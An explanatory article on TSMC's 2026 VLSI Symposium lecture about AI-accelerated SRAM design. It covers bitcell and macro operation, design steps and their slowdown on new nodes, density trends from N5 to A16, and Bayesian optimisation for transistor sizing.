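# TSMC's use of AI to speed up memory design

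## What TSMC said and which kind of memory it meant

Static random-access memory (SRAM) is the fast memory that sits on the same piece of silicon as a processor's logic. Processor caches are SRAM, as are most of the buffers where an AI accelerator keeps the numbers it is about to multiply. Engineers have to redesign this memory for every process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Much of that work falls to foundries, which make chips that other firms design. The largest foundry is TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company). Its customers cannot finish a chip for a new node until they have memory blocks that work on it, so delays in memory design delay their chips.

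On 15 June 2026, Tsung-Yung Jonathan Chang of TSMC gave a lecture in Honolulu titled "AI for Accelerating Memory Development". The abstract described the gain as at least a doubling of productivity "annually".

### The lecture and its abstract

Chang spoke at the Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits, a yearly conference on chip manufacturing and circuit design (VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration). According to the VLSI Symposium's *2026 Technical Program* (2026), the lecture was on the Monday, which the organisers set aside for short courses, or sets of tutorials. Researchers presented their papers, with measurements, in the technical sessions from Tuesday on, so Chang's lecture did not need a supporting paper.

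Chang's lecture was the second of eight in the VLSI Symposium's circuits course, "AI-Driven Design Acceleration: Learning Across Circuits, Technology, and Yield". Vanessa Chen of Carnegie Mellon University and Kenichi Okada of the Institute of Science Tokyo organised the course. The lecture was scheduled from 9:25 to 10:15.

The programme lists Chang under TSMC without a job title. The author database CSAuthors, on its page *Tsung-Yung Jonathan Chang*, lists at least 52 papers between 2013 and 2025 and notes that the engineers' association IEEE made Chang a Fellow in 2018 for applying SRAM technology to low-power and high-performance computing. One of the 2025 papers describes a cache memory that runs at 3.7 GHz on a 3-nanometre process. The claim about AI therefore comes from a specialist in these circuits, who also works for a company with an interest in appearing quick.

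The abstract is four sentences long. Chang begins with the problem: on newer nodes it has become hard to reach "chip design convergence", the point at which a design meets all its targets at once, and to deliver finished memory designs in the time that customers are used to. Chang then gives the causes:

- Chips hold more and more transistors, and memory gets denser.
- Layout-dependent effects have to go into the calculation. A transistor behaves a little differently depending on what lies next to it, so a circuit that worked on paper can miss its targets once somebody has drawn it.
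- The rules for a design rule check (DRC), the automatic test that a drawing obeys the geometric limits of the factory, have become complex.
- Simulations take a long time to run.

Each of these slows a different step of the work. In the remaining two sentences, TSMC promises to show how AI can help, with SRAM as the "primary example", and says AI can "boost IP development productivity by at least 2X annually". IP, short for intellectual property, is the industry's name for a reusable circuit design.

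That figure could mean that productivity doubles every year, in which case a team would produce eight times as much per head after three years and 32 times as much after five. It could also mean that AI doubles productivity once, and that "annually" only means Chang counts output by the year. The wording fits the first reading better, but the second is a much more modest claim. In the paper's abstract, Chang also does not define productivity, which could be designs per engineer or designs per month, or give the starting point of the comparison.

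In the abstract, Chang does not claim that AI has become essential to designing memory. The closest remark is that timely delivery has become "increasingly challenging", from which a listener might infer that engineers can no longer manage without AI. No slides, recording or press report of the lecture seems to be public, so there is no good evidence that Chang called AI "essential". The lack of a record also limits what can be concluded from the 2X figure, because the organisers issued the programme in May, about a month before the event, and an abstract of this kind describes what a speaker intends to show.

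The announcement looks bold compared with the other abstracts in the course. In the lecture just before Chang's, Boris Murmann of the University of Hawaii called analog design, the design of circuits that work with continuously varying voltages, "stubbornly slow and largely manual". He asked whether AI would change that, given how little designers have used earlier automation. The question also applies to SRAM, because parts of a memory are effectively analog circuits. Only one other abstract in the course includes a figure for speed. In it, Tai-Lai Tung of the chip designer MediaTek promised floorplans, the arrangements of large blocks on a chip, "in hours rather than days". That claim covers one task and is much easier to check than a yearly rate for a whole job.

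### How six transistors hold a bit

A transistor on a chip works as a switch. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others. Chips use two types: NMOS transistors, which conduct when their gate voltage is high, and PMOS transistors, which conduct when it is low. Connecting one of each in series between the supply voltage and ground, with their gates joined, makes an inverter, whose output is low when its input is high and vice versa.

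The bitcell, the circuit that stores one bit, has two inverters in a loop, so the output of each is the input of the other. If the first output is high, the second is low, which keeps the first high. The opposite arrangement is just as stable. One of these states stands for 1 and the other for 0. "Static" means that the cell remains in its state for as long as it has power.

Four of the six transistors form the loop. Two are PMOS pull-ups, which connect the storage points to the supply, and two are NMOS pull-downs, which connect them to ground. The other two transistors are access transistors, which connect the storage points to the bitlines, a pair of long wires that run past all the cells in a column. Another wire, the wordline, runs along each row and switches the access transistors of every cell in it. While the wordline is low, the cell is disconnected from the bitlines and holds its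 bit.

To read the cell, the surrounding circuit charges both bitlines to the supply voltage, disconnects them from the supply and raises the wordline. On the side where the storage point is low, current flows from the bitline through the access transistor and the pull-down transistor to ground, so that bitline's voltage starts to fall. The other bitline stays at the supply voltage, and the stored bit determines which of the two falls.

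A bitline is a long wire and a bitcell is a very weak source of current, so it would take far too long to wait for the bitline to reach zero. Instead a sense amplifier, a circuit that detects small voltage differences, compares the two bitlines once they are perhaps a tenth of a volt apart. The time this takes is roughly

t = C × ΔV / I

where C is the capacitance of the bitline (how much charge it holds per volt), ΔV is the difference that the amplifier needs and I is the current through the cell. Take 20 femtofarads, 0.1 volts and 20 microamperes as round figures for illustration, and t comes to 100 picoseconds. At 3.7 GHz, the speed of the cache memory in Chang's paper, a whole clock cycle lasts about 270 picoseconds. A cell whose current is half as large as planned would use up most of the cycle on this one step.

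To write a bit, a write driver pulls one bitline to ground and keeps the other high, and the wordline goes high. The grounded bitline then pulls down the voltage of the high storage point through the access transistor. Once that voltage drops below the opposite inverter's switching point, the loop flips and the cell settles in its new state.

Reading and writing place opposite requirements on the same access transistors. During a read, current from the bitline raises the low storage point slightly above ground. If it rises too far, the loop flips and the bit is lost, so the access transistor should be weak compared with the pull-down. During a write, the access transistor has to drain the high storage point while the pull-up keeps feeding it, so it should be strong compared with the pull-up. The usual compromise makes the pull-down the strongest of the three and the pull-up the weakest. Designers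 can't easily solve the problem with bigger transistors, because any extra cell width is repeated more than eight million times in one megabyte of SRAM, which has about 50 million transistors in its bitcells alone.

### Macros, memory compilers and IP

Chip designers place memory in a chip as macros, not as single bitcells. A macro is a finished memory block that contains an array of bitcells and everything needed to read and write them.

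A small memory macro might hold 1,024 words of 32 bits each, or 32,768 bits. One column of 1,024 cells per bit would make the bitlines very long and slow, so a designer might fold the array into 256 rows and 128 columns. Eight of the ten address bits go to the row decoder, which raises one of the 256 wordlines. The other two go to the column multiplexer, a set of switches that connects one column out of every four to a sense amplifier. When a read begins, all 128 cells in the row start to discharge their bitlines, but only 32 columns connect to the 32 sense amplifiers, so the discharge on the other 96 is wasted.

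During a write to the same row, those 96 cells undergo what amounts to a read, with the same risk of flipping. A cell must therefore keep its value through far more reads than the program running on the chip requests.

The area around the array also contains write drivers, circuits that charge the bitlines, and a control block that times the whole sequence. If the sense amplifiers switch on before the bitline voltages are far enough apart, the macro returns a wrong bit. Switching them on later than necessary slows the memory. Many designs include a dummy column that imitates a real bitline and triggers the amplifiers when it has discharged far enough, so the timing adjusts to the speed of the transistors on that chip.

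Different chips need different macros. A processor may use a large one for its cache and dozens of small ones elsewhere, all with different numbers of words and bits. Drawing each by hand would be impractical, so engineers write a memory compiler, which is software that builds macros of many shapes from one set of parts. These parts, such as the bitcell, a slice of the row decoder and a sense amplifier, fit together like tiles. The user enters the number of words, the word length and a few options, and the compiler produces the layout, a circuit description for simulation, models of timing and power, and an outline that shows where the connections are.

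This makes the compiler much more work to design than any single macro. A compiler that offered 100 word counts, 50 word lengths and three ways of folding the array, for example, would have 15,000 possible macros. The team has to be confident in every one, including those no customer has ordered yet, and a change to a shared part affects them all.

Macros and compilers are both IP in the sense used in Chang's abstract. The foundry or a specialist supplier designs them once, and many chip companies use them in their products. The users include designers of application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips for one application or one customer, such as an AI accelerator that a cloud company orders for its own data centres. The designers of such a chip generally use the memory as supplied and spend their effort on the logic that makes their chip different.

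A large share of a chip can depend on this IP. Nenni (2025), in *Accelerating SRAM Design Cycles*, put SRAM at nearly 40% of the area of a mobile phone's main chip. The article is a write-up of a joint talk by MediaTek and Siemens EDA, which sells SRAM design software and so has reason to stress SRAM's importance.

### SPICE simulation and corners

Designers rely on SPICE simulation to check that a macro will work before a factory makes it. SPICE began as a program at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, and the name now covers a family of simulators that share its approach. The input lists every transistor, wire and capacitance in a circuit and includes equations that describe how each transistor behaves. The simulator advances in tiny time steps. At each step it starts with trial voltages at all the connection points, computes the current through every component, and checks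 whether the currents into each point add up to zero, as they must because charge is conserved. If they do not, the simulator corrects the voltages and tries again. Once they do, it moves on to the next step.

The result is accurate if the transistor equations are, but the method is slow because it skips nothing. The small macro above has 196,608 transistors in its bitcells alone, and one read can take thousands of time steps. Designers usually cut the circuit down to the path the signal takes, keeping one real cell and replacing the others on the bitline with a simple load. Even then, each run covers only one set of conditions.

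A chip has to work under many conditions. Wafers vary, and on some the transistors are faster than intended. The supply voltage drops when a processor is busy. A chip in a car may start below freezing, while one in a server runs hot all year. Engineers call each combination of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature a corner, and they test the circuit at the extremes, assuming that if it works there, it will work in between.

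Chip designers conventionally consider five cases of manufacturing variation: typical, both transistor types fast, both slow, and two mixed cases with one type fast and the other slow. The mixed cases are especially difficult for SRAM. With slow NMOS and fast PMOS, the access transistors are weak and the pull-ups are strong, which is the worst combination for a write. With fast NMOS and slow PMOS, the inverters switch at a lower voltage, and a read is more likely to flip the cell. Design changes that reduce one of these problems tend to worsen the other.

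Five manufacturing cases, three voltages and three temperatures make 45 corners. If the team behind a compiler simulates 100 representative macros at every corner, that is 4,500 runs for one version of the design, and each revision can mean repeating them. Corners cover shifts shared by all the transistors of a type on a chip, but not chance differences between neighbouring transistors in the same bitcell. With millions of cells on a chip, some will be badly mismatched, and estimating how many takes statistics as well as simulation.

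### The difference from DRAM and high-bandwidth memory

Most news about AI and memory in 2026 concerns a different technology, dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which is the main memory of computers and phones. A DRAM cell has one transistor and a capacitor, which stores a bit as the presence or absence of charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second. Reading a cell also drains it, so each read ends with a rewrite. But a DRAM cell is far smaller than a six-transistor cell and costs much less per bit.

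Good DRAM capacitors need a specialized manufacturing process that is poorly suited to logic, so DRAM is made on separate chips by other companies. In *台積電將進軍先進記憶體戰場？*, an article in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, 張 (2026) names Samsung, SK hynix and Micron as the manufacturers TSMC would face if it entered the business. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM. It is a stack of vertically connected DRAM chips placed beside the processor in the same package. TSMC assembles these packages, but the memory makers supply the DRAM.

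SRAM needs only the transistors that the logic process already provides, so it can share a chip with the logic, and a foundry that does not sell memory chips still employs memory designers. The symposium covered embedded memory (memory on the logic chip) and DRAM in separate workshops the day before Chang's lecture. The first was mostly about the difficulty of making SRAM any smaller, and the second was about DRAM transistors, with speakers from Micron and SK hynix. A third workshop, on manufacturing, is easier to confuse with Chang's subject because it included a talk by Pei Lin Pai of the memory maker Winbond on "AI Assisted Memory Technology Development". But that workshop was about using machine learning to find and reduce defects in production, while Chang's abstract is about circuit design.

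Faster SRAM design would therefore not directly ease the DRAM shortage, which 張 attributes to the growth of AI. The shortage is in factory output, whereas Chang was proposing to save designers' time.

In November, Liu reported in *TSMC Weighs Making Advanced Memory Chips to Capture More AI Spending* that TSMC was considering making such chips, citing two people with direct knowledge. By 張's account of that report, the product was 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically, and Nvidia had requested it. A TSMC spokesperson replied that the company keeps to its foundry business. Tom's Hardware treated this as a denial in *TSMC denies exploring 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request*, although the quoted reply does not mention DRAM. In *TSMC reaffirms foundry focus after report of 3D DRAM plans for Nvidia*, Hsiao (2026) found that industry figures in Taiwan doubted TSMC would enter the memory business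 on a large scale soon.

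## The steps in designing an SRAM and why they take longer on new nodes

An SRAM design goes through about ten steps, and the team repeats many of them. A simulation near the end can show that a transistor size chosen near the start is wrong. The team then has to correct it and redraw, recheck and resimulate everything that depends on it. On new process nodes, the steps take longer and teams tend to repeat them more often.

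### From specification to release

Companies divide the work differently and do some of it in parallel, but the usual order is:

1. The team agrees on a specification with the people who will use the memory. It sets the range of word counts and word lengths, the clock speed, the lowest supply voltage, the corners, and the limits on power and area.
2. Circuit designers choose a bitcell and the circuits around it. A foundry usually offers a high-density cell and a larger, faster high-current cell. The designers also decide how many cells share a bitline. The result is a schematic, a diagram of how the transistors connect.
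3. They choose the size of each transistor in the decoder, sense amplifiers, drivers and control block, and simulate the circuit. They rarely change the bitcell itself, because process engineers develop it together with the node.
4. They estimate how many cells on a full chip will fail because of chance differences between transistors. If the number is too high, they change the sizes, put fewer cells on each bitline or add a circuit that helps with writing.
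5. Layout engineers turn the sized schematic into a drawing of every layer of the chip. Software runs the DRC and also compares the drawing with the schematic. If a sense amplifier does not fit in the width of the columns it serves, it goes back to the circuit designers.
6. An extraction program calculates the resistance and capacitance of the wires in the drawing and records what surrounds each transistor. Its output is a new, much larger circuit description.
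7. The designers simulate the extracted circuit. If the bitline discharges more slowly than they had assumed, the sense amplifier may switch on too early. They then have to change the timing, redraw part of the layout and extract it again.
8. They produce timing and power models, the tables in which a chip designer's software looks up the macro's speed and energy use. A macro that misses its clock speed at any corner needs new transistor sizes.
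9. The factory makes a test chip, and engineers measure it across the range of voltages and temperatures. Faults at this stage cost the most, because a corrected chip needs new masks (the patterned plates that print each layer) and another run through the factory. The most advanced chips can go through 1,000 process steps or more, according to LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*.
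10. The team releases the layout, the models and the documentation. Any later correction affects customers who have already placed the macro in their chips.

Foundries also use SRAM test chips to check whether a manufacturing process works. According to TSMC's *Logic*, a web page of the company's research abstracts, the N5 process passed qualification with a 256-megabit SRAM and a large logic chip. For N2, TSMC again used a 256-megabit SRAM, with a yield of roughly 90% or more, before moving to mass production. Memory designers therefore have to start while the process is still changing. If the foundry revises a transistor model or design rule, they may have to return to an earlier step even if they made no mistake.

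Koki Tsurusaki of Rapidus, a Japanese foundry, described a similar problem in the same course as Chang's lecture. Tsurusaki wrote in the VLSI Symposium programme that manufacturing problems are often found only after a design is final, and called the separation of design from manufacturing the main obstacle to releasing products quickly. Rapidus is developing AI software to address this, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the problem.

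The time a team spends can be written roughly as

T = T₀ + n × (t_layout + t_checks + t_extraction + t_simulation)

where T₀ is the work done once and n is the number of passes through the loop. With made-up figures, four passes of three weeks take 12 weeks, while six passes of five weeks take 30. A node that makes each pass somewhat longer and also adds a few passes can more than double the total.

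### How each cause in Chang's abstract slows the work

Rare failures matter more as transistor counts rise. If one bitcell in a billion fails, a chip with ten million cells has about a 1% chance of containing a bad one, while a chip with a billion cells contains one on average. The team has to design for rarer failures as memories grow, and these take more simulations to find.

Denser memory also uses very small transistors, which differ more from each other. *A 5nm 135Mb SRAM in EUV and High-Mobility-Channel FinFET Technology* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) links smaller bitcells to greater random variation in threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which a transistor switches on. Irregularities average out less over a smaller gate. In the usual approximation, the spread is proportional to 1/√A, where A is the transistor's gate area, so halving the area increases the spread by about 41%.

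Layout-dependent effects mostly add design passes. The materials around a transistor put its silicon under mechanical stress, which changes how easily current flows. The amount of stress depends on how far the strip of silicon extends on each side of the transistor and on what lies beyond the strip. Nearby structures can also affect manufacturing steps such as doping, the addition of impurities that control a transistor's behaviour. A schematic doesn't show these distances, so designers have to guess a transistor's surroundings when they first choose its size.

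This is manageable inside a memory array because almost every cell has the same neighbours. Cells at the edge have different ones, so layout engineers usually add dummy cells around the array to give the outermost working cells normal surroundings. Sense amplifiers are harder because they compare two voltages using two matching halves, and different surroundings can make one half stronger. If the mismatch is 20 millivolts, the bitlines need another 20 millivolts of difference for the amplifier to read the bit reliably. With the earlier round figures of 20 femtofarads and 20 microamperes, that adds 20 picoseconds to the read. Moving a transistor to correct the mismatch also changes the surroundings of its neighbours, which may need correcting too.

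Complex design rules make layout slower. Older rules mostly set minimum widths and gaps. On advanced nodes, the permitted gap between two wires can depend on their widths, how far they run side by side and which mask prints each one, so fixing one violation can create another. SRAM layout is further complicated because the bitcell often follows special rules that allow tighter spacing than in ordinary logic, and the two sets of rules meet at the edge of the array.

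Some design rules get easier on new nodes, though. On N5, TSMC introduced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for more than ten mask steps, each replacing at least three older ones, according to the industry site SemiWiki. When one mask can print a whole layer, engineers no longer have to divide that layer's shapes between several masks.

The last item in Chang's abstract is simulation time, and much of the increase comes from extraction. In a schematic, a bitline is a single point with one voltage, no matter how many cells connect to it. A real bitline has resistance, so the voltage at one end lags behind that at the other. The extraction program represents the wire as a chain of short pieces, often one or more per cell. Each piece has a resistor, a capacitor to ground and capacitors to the wires beside it.

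In the small macro with 256 rows and 128 columns, a detailed extraction can raise the number of points where the simulator has to calculate a voltage from about 66,000 to about 688,000. The lower figure counts two storage points in each of the 32,768 cells, plus 256 bitlines and 256 wordlines. After extraction, each transistor terminal can become a separate point, because there is a small resistance between it and the next. Six transistors with three terminals each make 18 points per cell, or about 590,000 in the array. Dividing the bitlines and wordlines into one piece per cell adds another 98,000. The capacitors between neighbouring wires also connect equations that used to be separate, so the running time usually rises by a larger factor than the number of points.

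Designers can still leave out most of the array, as they do before layout, but the shortcut is less safe when wires have high resistance. A cell next to the sense amplifier and a cell at the far end no longer have the same bitline in any useful sense, and both need simulating. The delay of the wire alone is approximately

t_wire = R × C / 2

where R and C are its total resistance and capacitance. Both grow in proportion to length, so a bitline twice as long has four times the wire delay.

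Published designs include features to limit the effects of wire resistance and capacitance. *A 4.24GHz 128X256 SRAM Operating Double Pump Read Write Same Cycle* (2023) describes a 5-nanometre memory that uses doubled metal wiring for this purpose. A journal abstract on IEEE SSCS's *bit density*, a page from the IEEE's society for chip circuits, describes a 3-nanometre memory whose timing circuit tracks the resistance of its wires.

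Chang's abstract doesn't quantify any of these causes. Foundries share their rule manuals with customers in confidence, and there seem to be no public counts of rules, simulation hours or engineer-months per SRAM for TSMC's nodes. The closest published figure is from LaPedus, who reports that chipmakers used to develop a new process every 18 to 24 months and now take 24 to 36. That figure covers whole processes, and taken alone it would mean that memory designers have more time per node.

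But foundries also sell variants between the main nodes. TSMC designed N2P, a faster version of N2, to accept existing N2 layouts. According to *Dr. L.C. Lu on TSMC Advanced Technology Design Solutions* (Nenni, 2026), it also kept a later variant, N2U, compatible with existing designs. Both should need little new memory layout. A16 will probably need much more because it supplies power from the back of the chip. The public evidence supports Chang's explanation of why the work has become harder, but doesn't show how much harder.

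### SRAM density from N5 to A16

TSMC's high-density bitcell on N5, announced in 2019, has an area of 0.021 square micrometres (µm²). Its high-density bitcell on N2, two generations later, has the same area.

SRAM scaling had already begun to slow at N5. SemiWiki put N5's logic density at 1.84 times that of the 7-nanometre process, but its SRAM density at only 1.35 times. In the next generation, the SRAM cell almost stopped shrinking. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that TSMC's original 3-nanometre process, N3B, had a cell of 0.0199 µm², about 5% smaller than on N5. The more widely used N3E went back to the N5 size of 0.021 µm². WikiChip Fuse calculated that on a hypothetical chip with ten billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM, the memory would take up 17.6% of the area on TSMC's 16-nanometre process, 22.5% on N5 and nearly 30% on N3.

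*Memory*, a page of TSMC research abstracts, lists a macro density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre (Mb/mm²) for N2, 1.1 times that of the previous node. The cell did not get smaller, so most of the gain had to come from shrinking the area around it. A macro filled entirely with bitcells would hold 47.6 million bits per square millimetre. The N2 macro reaches 80% of that, or 84% if TSMC counts a megabit as 1,048,576 bits.

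Chang, quoted by LaPedus, attributes this to N2's nanosheet transistors, in which the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon. These transistors have a higher ratio of on current to off current. Every unselected cell on a bitline leaks a little, and enough leakage can hide the selected cell's signal. The higher ratio let TSMC put up to 512 cells on a bitline instead of 256, so the macro needs fewer sense amplifiers and write drivers for the same number of bits.

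TSMC also joined two banks of 512 rows with a "flying bitline", a wire that runs over the nearer bank to connect the farther one to shared circuits. This raised the bitline's resistance and capacitance, so the designers had to place extra circuits at its far end to help with writing and recharging.

*A 2nm 37.4 Mbit/mm² Dual-Rail SRAM* (Takamatsu, 2026), presented at the symposium in Honolulu, describes a second 2-nanometre memory. It is about 2% less dense than the 2025 macro, but TSMC designed it to save energy. Density can differ far more between memories designed for different purposes. The IEEE CAS talk abstract *Embedded SRAM Design Challenges on the Cutting-Edge Logic Technologies* gives densities of 27.6 and 21.1 Mb/mm² for two 3-nanometre memories built for speed, while a 3-nanometre dual-rail design on the IEEE SSCS page reaches 35.5 Mb/mm². A single density figure for each node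 can therefore be misleading.

*A16 Angstrom-class CMOS Technology featuring Enhanced Nanosheet Transistors with SuperPower Rail* (Yeap, 2026) reports up to 10% higher chip density for A16 than for N2P on an ARM processor core. One reported figure puts the gain in SRAM cell density from N2 to A16 at 2%, which would mean a cell of about 0.0206 µm². The 2% is unconfirmed because Yeap's abstract and the figures released with it don't include SRAM density.

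A small gain is plausible. Moving the power wires to the back of a chip frees space for signal wires, which helps logic that is short of routing space. A bitcell benefits less because it is already a tightly packed, regular pattern. According to LaPedus, Intel found that putting its own type of backside power connection inside the bitcell made the cell significantly larger. TSMC's connection has a different design, so Intel's result may not apply to A16.

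| Process | High-density bitcell | Macro density (Mb/mm²) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 0.021 µm² | not given in the abstract | TSMC |
| N3B | 0.0199 µm² | 33.55 (estimate) | WikiChip Fuse |
| N3E | 0.021 µm² | 31.8 (estimate) | WikiChip Fuse |
| 3 nm, dual-rail | not given in the abstract | 35.5 | IEEE SSCS |
| N2 | 0.021 µm² | 38.1 | TSMC |
| 2 nm, dual-rail | not given in the abstract | 37.42 | VLSI Symposium |
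| A16 | no figure in the abstract | no figure in the abstract | VLSI Symposium |

WikiChip Fuse's estimates use binary megabits, and they assume the same overhead for the surrounding circuits on both processes.

### What TSMC added around the cell in its 2026 design

The 2026 memory, whose paper also lists Chang as an author, has three features that save energy without shrinking the bitcell. Each gives the designers more to size, draw and simulate.

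"Dual-rail" means the macro has two power supplies, one for the bitcells and one for most of the other circuits. Bitcells need a fairly high voltage because the weakest of them fail at low voltage. The energy a circuit uses each time it switches is roughly proportional to its capacitance times the square of its supply voltage, so lowering the supply of the other circuits from 0.75 to 0.55 volts, for example, cuts their switching energy by 46%. Nenni reports that TSMC's "hybrid" dual-rail design works at more than 200 millivolts below a single-supply design and saves about 40% of the energy.

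Signals that cross from the lower voltage to the higher one need level shifters, small conversion circuits that take up area and use some of the energy saved. The IEEE CAS abstract also lists slower operation at low voltage as a drawback. Designers also have more to simulate, because with three voltages on each of two supplies, the 45 corners of a single-supply macro become 135 unless they can rule some out.

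Read tracking addresses a side effect of the long, divided bitlines. As in many SRAMs, a dummy bitline sets the read timing. The real bitlines in this macro are either near or far, and the far ones discharge more slowly. If the timing always allows for a far bitline, the wordline stays on too long when the row is near. The near bitline's voltage then falls further than the sense amplifier needs, and the macro uses extra energy to recharge it. Takamatsu's design has tracking for both kinds and selects between them by row address, so the wordline can switch off sooner for a near row. According to the VLSI Symposium abstract, this reduces the excess voltage swing by 45% in the worst case and the switching power of reads by 8.5% on average.

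Write assist helps the access transistor overpower the pull-up. On N5, each transistor had a whole number of fins (thin ridges of silicon), and SemiWiki notes that the high-density cell had room for only one fin in each of its six transistors. Designers could no longer make one transistor stronger by giving it more fins. Nanosheets can have different widths, which gives designers back some control over transistor strength, but a dense cell still has little spare space.

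TSMC's 5-nanometre memory used two techniques to help write data to its cells. The first lowers the supply voltage of the selected cells during a write, which weakens their pull-up transistors. In the second, called negative bitline, the write driver pulls the bitline to ground and a capacitor then pushes it slightly below zero. This increases the voltage between the gate and the bitline side of the access transistor, so the transistor conducts more strongly. SemiWiki reports that, in measurements on a 135-megabit test chip, the negative bitline allowed the memory to work at a supply voltage 300 millivolts lower.

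The right size for that capacitor depends on the length of the bitline. A capacitor large enough for a long bitline pushes a short bitline further below zero than necessary, which wastes energy. On N5, TSMC made the capacitor from metal strips above the array, so its size could grow with the length of the bitline. The 2026 design has near and far bitlines in the same macro, so it adjusts the capacitance according to the row, as it does with read timing. According to the abstract, this cuts the switching power of writes by up to 15% on average.

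The test chip used 2.28 picojoules per access, 41% less than the 3.89 picojoules used by the 3-nanometre dual-rail memory on the IEEE SSCS page, while its density was only 5% higher. The energy comparison is rough because the two macros may read and write different numbers of bits per access.

The savings require checking more cases. Near and far rows each need read and write simulations, and the timing for both must be correct at every corner and for every macro size a compiler offers. The abstract does not mention how long the design took or whether TSMC used AI for any of it.

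## Choosing the circuit and sizing its transistors

Designers usually choose a memory's organisation and transistor sizes by adjusting a few values, simulating the circuit and adjusting again. Software can do the same if someone first defines precisely what counts as a good design.

### The task as an optimisation problem

A list of values, x, describes each candidate design. Some values come from a short menu, such as the type of bitcell, the threshold voltage of each transistor and the number of rows. Others, such as transistor widths, vary almost continuously. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2027), in *Topology as a Design Variable*, state the task as

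minimise F(x) = (delay, power, area, −SNM)

subject to g₁(x) ≤ 0, …, g_K(x) ≤ 0

Delay, power and area are the three usual measures of a circuit, known together as PPA (power, performance and area). SNM is the static noise margin, the largest voltage disturbance that a bitcell can withstand without losing its bit. It has a minus sign because a larger margin is better. Each g is a limit, such as "read delay minus 4 nanoseconds". A real memory has to meet every limit at every corner, so the relevant delay is the worst one across the corners. The limits can also include a maximum failure probability, which requires a separate calculation.

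The goals conflict, so there is rarely a single best design. Researchers look for the Pareto front, the set of designs in which improving on one goal means doing worse on another.

Some of the variables can't be chosen independently because the memory's capacity is fixed. In *OpenOpt* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), rows × columns × arrays must equal 262,144 bits, or 32 kilobytes. Smaller arrays have faster bitlines but need more decoders and sense amplifiers in total.

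Even a small version of this problem has too many combinations to try them all. *OpenYield* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a free test suite for SRAM research, varies three widths and one length of a six-transistor (6T) cell in 5-nanometre steps, from half to one and a half times their starting values. It also allows three threshold voltages for each transistor type. With its starting sizes, that makes 42 × 19 × 28 × 11 × 9, or about 2.2 million, possible cells. OpenOpt's choices of rows, columns and column multiplexer multiply this by 84 if the row and column counts double at each step, for a total of 186 million designs.

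In one of the OpenYield tests, simulating an array of only 64 cells took about 1.6 seconds on average. At that speed, 186 million simulations would take nine years, and covering 45 corners would take about 400 years. Wang, Ma and colleagues also vary ten sizes in the sense amplifiers, wordline drivers and precharge circuits. Allowing five values for each would multiply the number of simulations by almost ten million.

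### Surrogate models and expected improvement

A surrogate model is a fast statistical model that engineers train on simulation results and use in place of most further simulations. The best-known way to search with one is Bayesian optimisation. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, recommends it for problems with fewer than about 20 variables in which each evaluation is slow and a few hundred are affordable. It works as follows:

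1. Simulate a few designs spread across the permitted range, often at random.
2. Fit the surrogate to the results. For any untried design, it gives a prediction and an uncertainty.
3. Use both numbers to calculate how much each candidate is likely to improve on the best design so far. This needs no simulation, so the software can compare thousands of candidates.
4. Simulate the candidate with the highest score.
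5. Add the result to the data, refit the surrogate and return to step 3 until the simulation budget runs out.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which rests on the assumption that similar designs perform similarly. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), sets how strongly the results for two designs are related, and it shrinks as the designs get further apart. The prediction μ and its standard deviation σ for a new design x are

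μ(x) = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here y is the list of simulated results and m is the estimate before any simulation. K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of simulated designs, and the vector k holds the kernel values between the new design and each simulated one. μ approaches the known result and σ approaches zero as the new design gets closer to a simulated one.

For a quantity such as delay, where lower is better, *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) defines the improvement as the best result so far, y*, minus the new result, or zero if the new result is worse. Its average over the surrogate's uncertainty is the expected improvement:

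EI(x) = (y* − μ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (y* − μ) / σ

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. The first term is larger for designs with good predicted performance, and the second is larger for designs where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain.

Suppose a designer wants to reduce a delay by changing the width of one transistor. Simulations gave delays of 120 picoseconds (ps) at 200 nanometres and 100 ps at 400 nanometres. The designer sets m to 110 ps and uses the kernel 100 × exp(−(d/200)²), where d is the difference in width, so the standard deviation far from any data is 10 ps.

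For a candidate of 500 nanometres, the kernel values are 10.5 and 77.9. The entries of K⁻¹(y − m) are 0.158 and −0.158, so μ = 110 + 10.5 × 0.158 − 77.9 × 0.158, or about 99.3 ps. The second formula gives σ = 6.0 ps. Then z = 0.11, and the expected improvement is 0.65 × 0.544 + 5.96 × 0.397, or 2.7 ps.

| Width | Predicted delay | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 nm | 110.0 ps | 3.4 ps | 0.001 ps |
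| 500 nm | 99.3 ps | 6.0 ps | 2.7 ps |
| 600 nm | 104.5 ps | 9.2 ps | 1.9 ps |

The software next simulates the 500-nanometre candidate. The 600-nanometre candidate also scores well because its predicted delay is so uncertain, even though that prediction is worse than the 100 ps already achieved. If the new simulation gives 97 ps, refitting the model reduces the expected improvement at 600 nanometres to 0.5 ps, making that candidate a lower priority.

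If a design must meet limits, such as a maximum power, the software can multiply its expected improvement by the estimated probability that it meets them. If the 500-nanometre candidate had a 50% chance of meeting a power limit, its score would fall from 2.7 to 1.4.

### What these searches achieved on SRAM

Shen and colleagues gave five search methods 400 simulations each to size the transistors in a 6T cell. They report a design from RoSE-Opt, which combines Bayesian optimisation with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). The design raised the cell's read noise margin from 0.17 to 0.28 volts and reduced its area by 15%, but it used a third more power for writes and 5% more for reads.

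Wang, Wu and colleagues compared seven methods on the 32-kilobyte memory, using 1,500 simulations for each. They sped up the simulations by replacing inactive cells with simple electrical loads, as designers often do by hand. On the largest array in their speed test, this was 61 times faster than simulating the full circuit. In their accuracy tests, the errors were at most 0.22% for delay and 1.68% for power.

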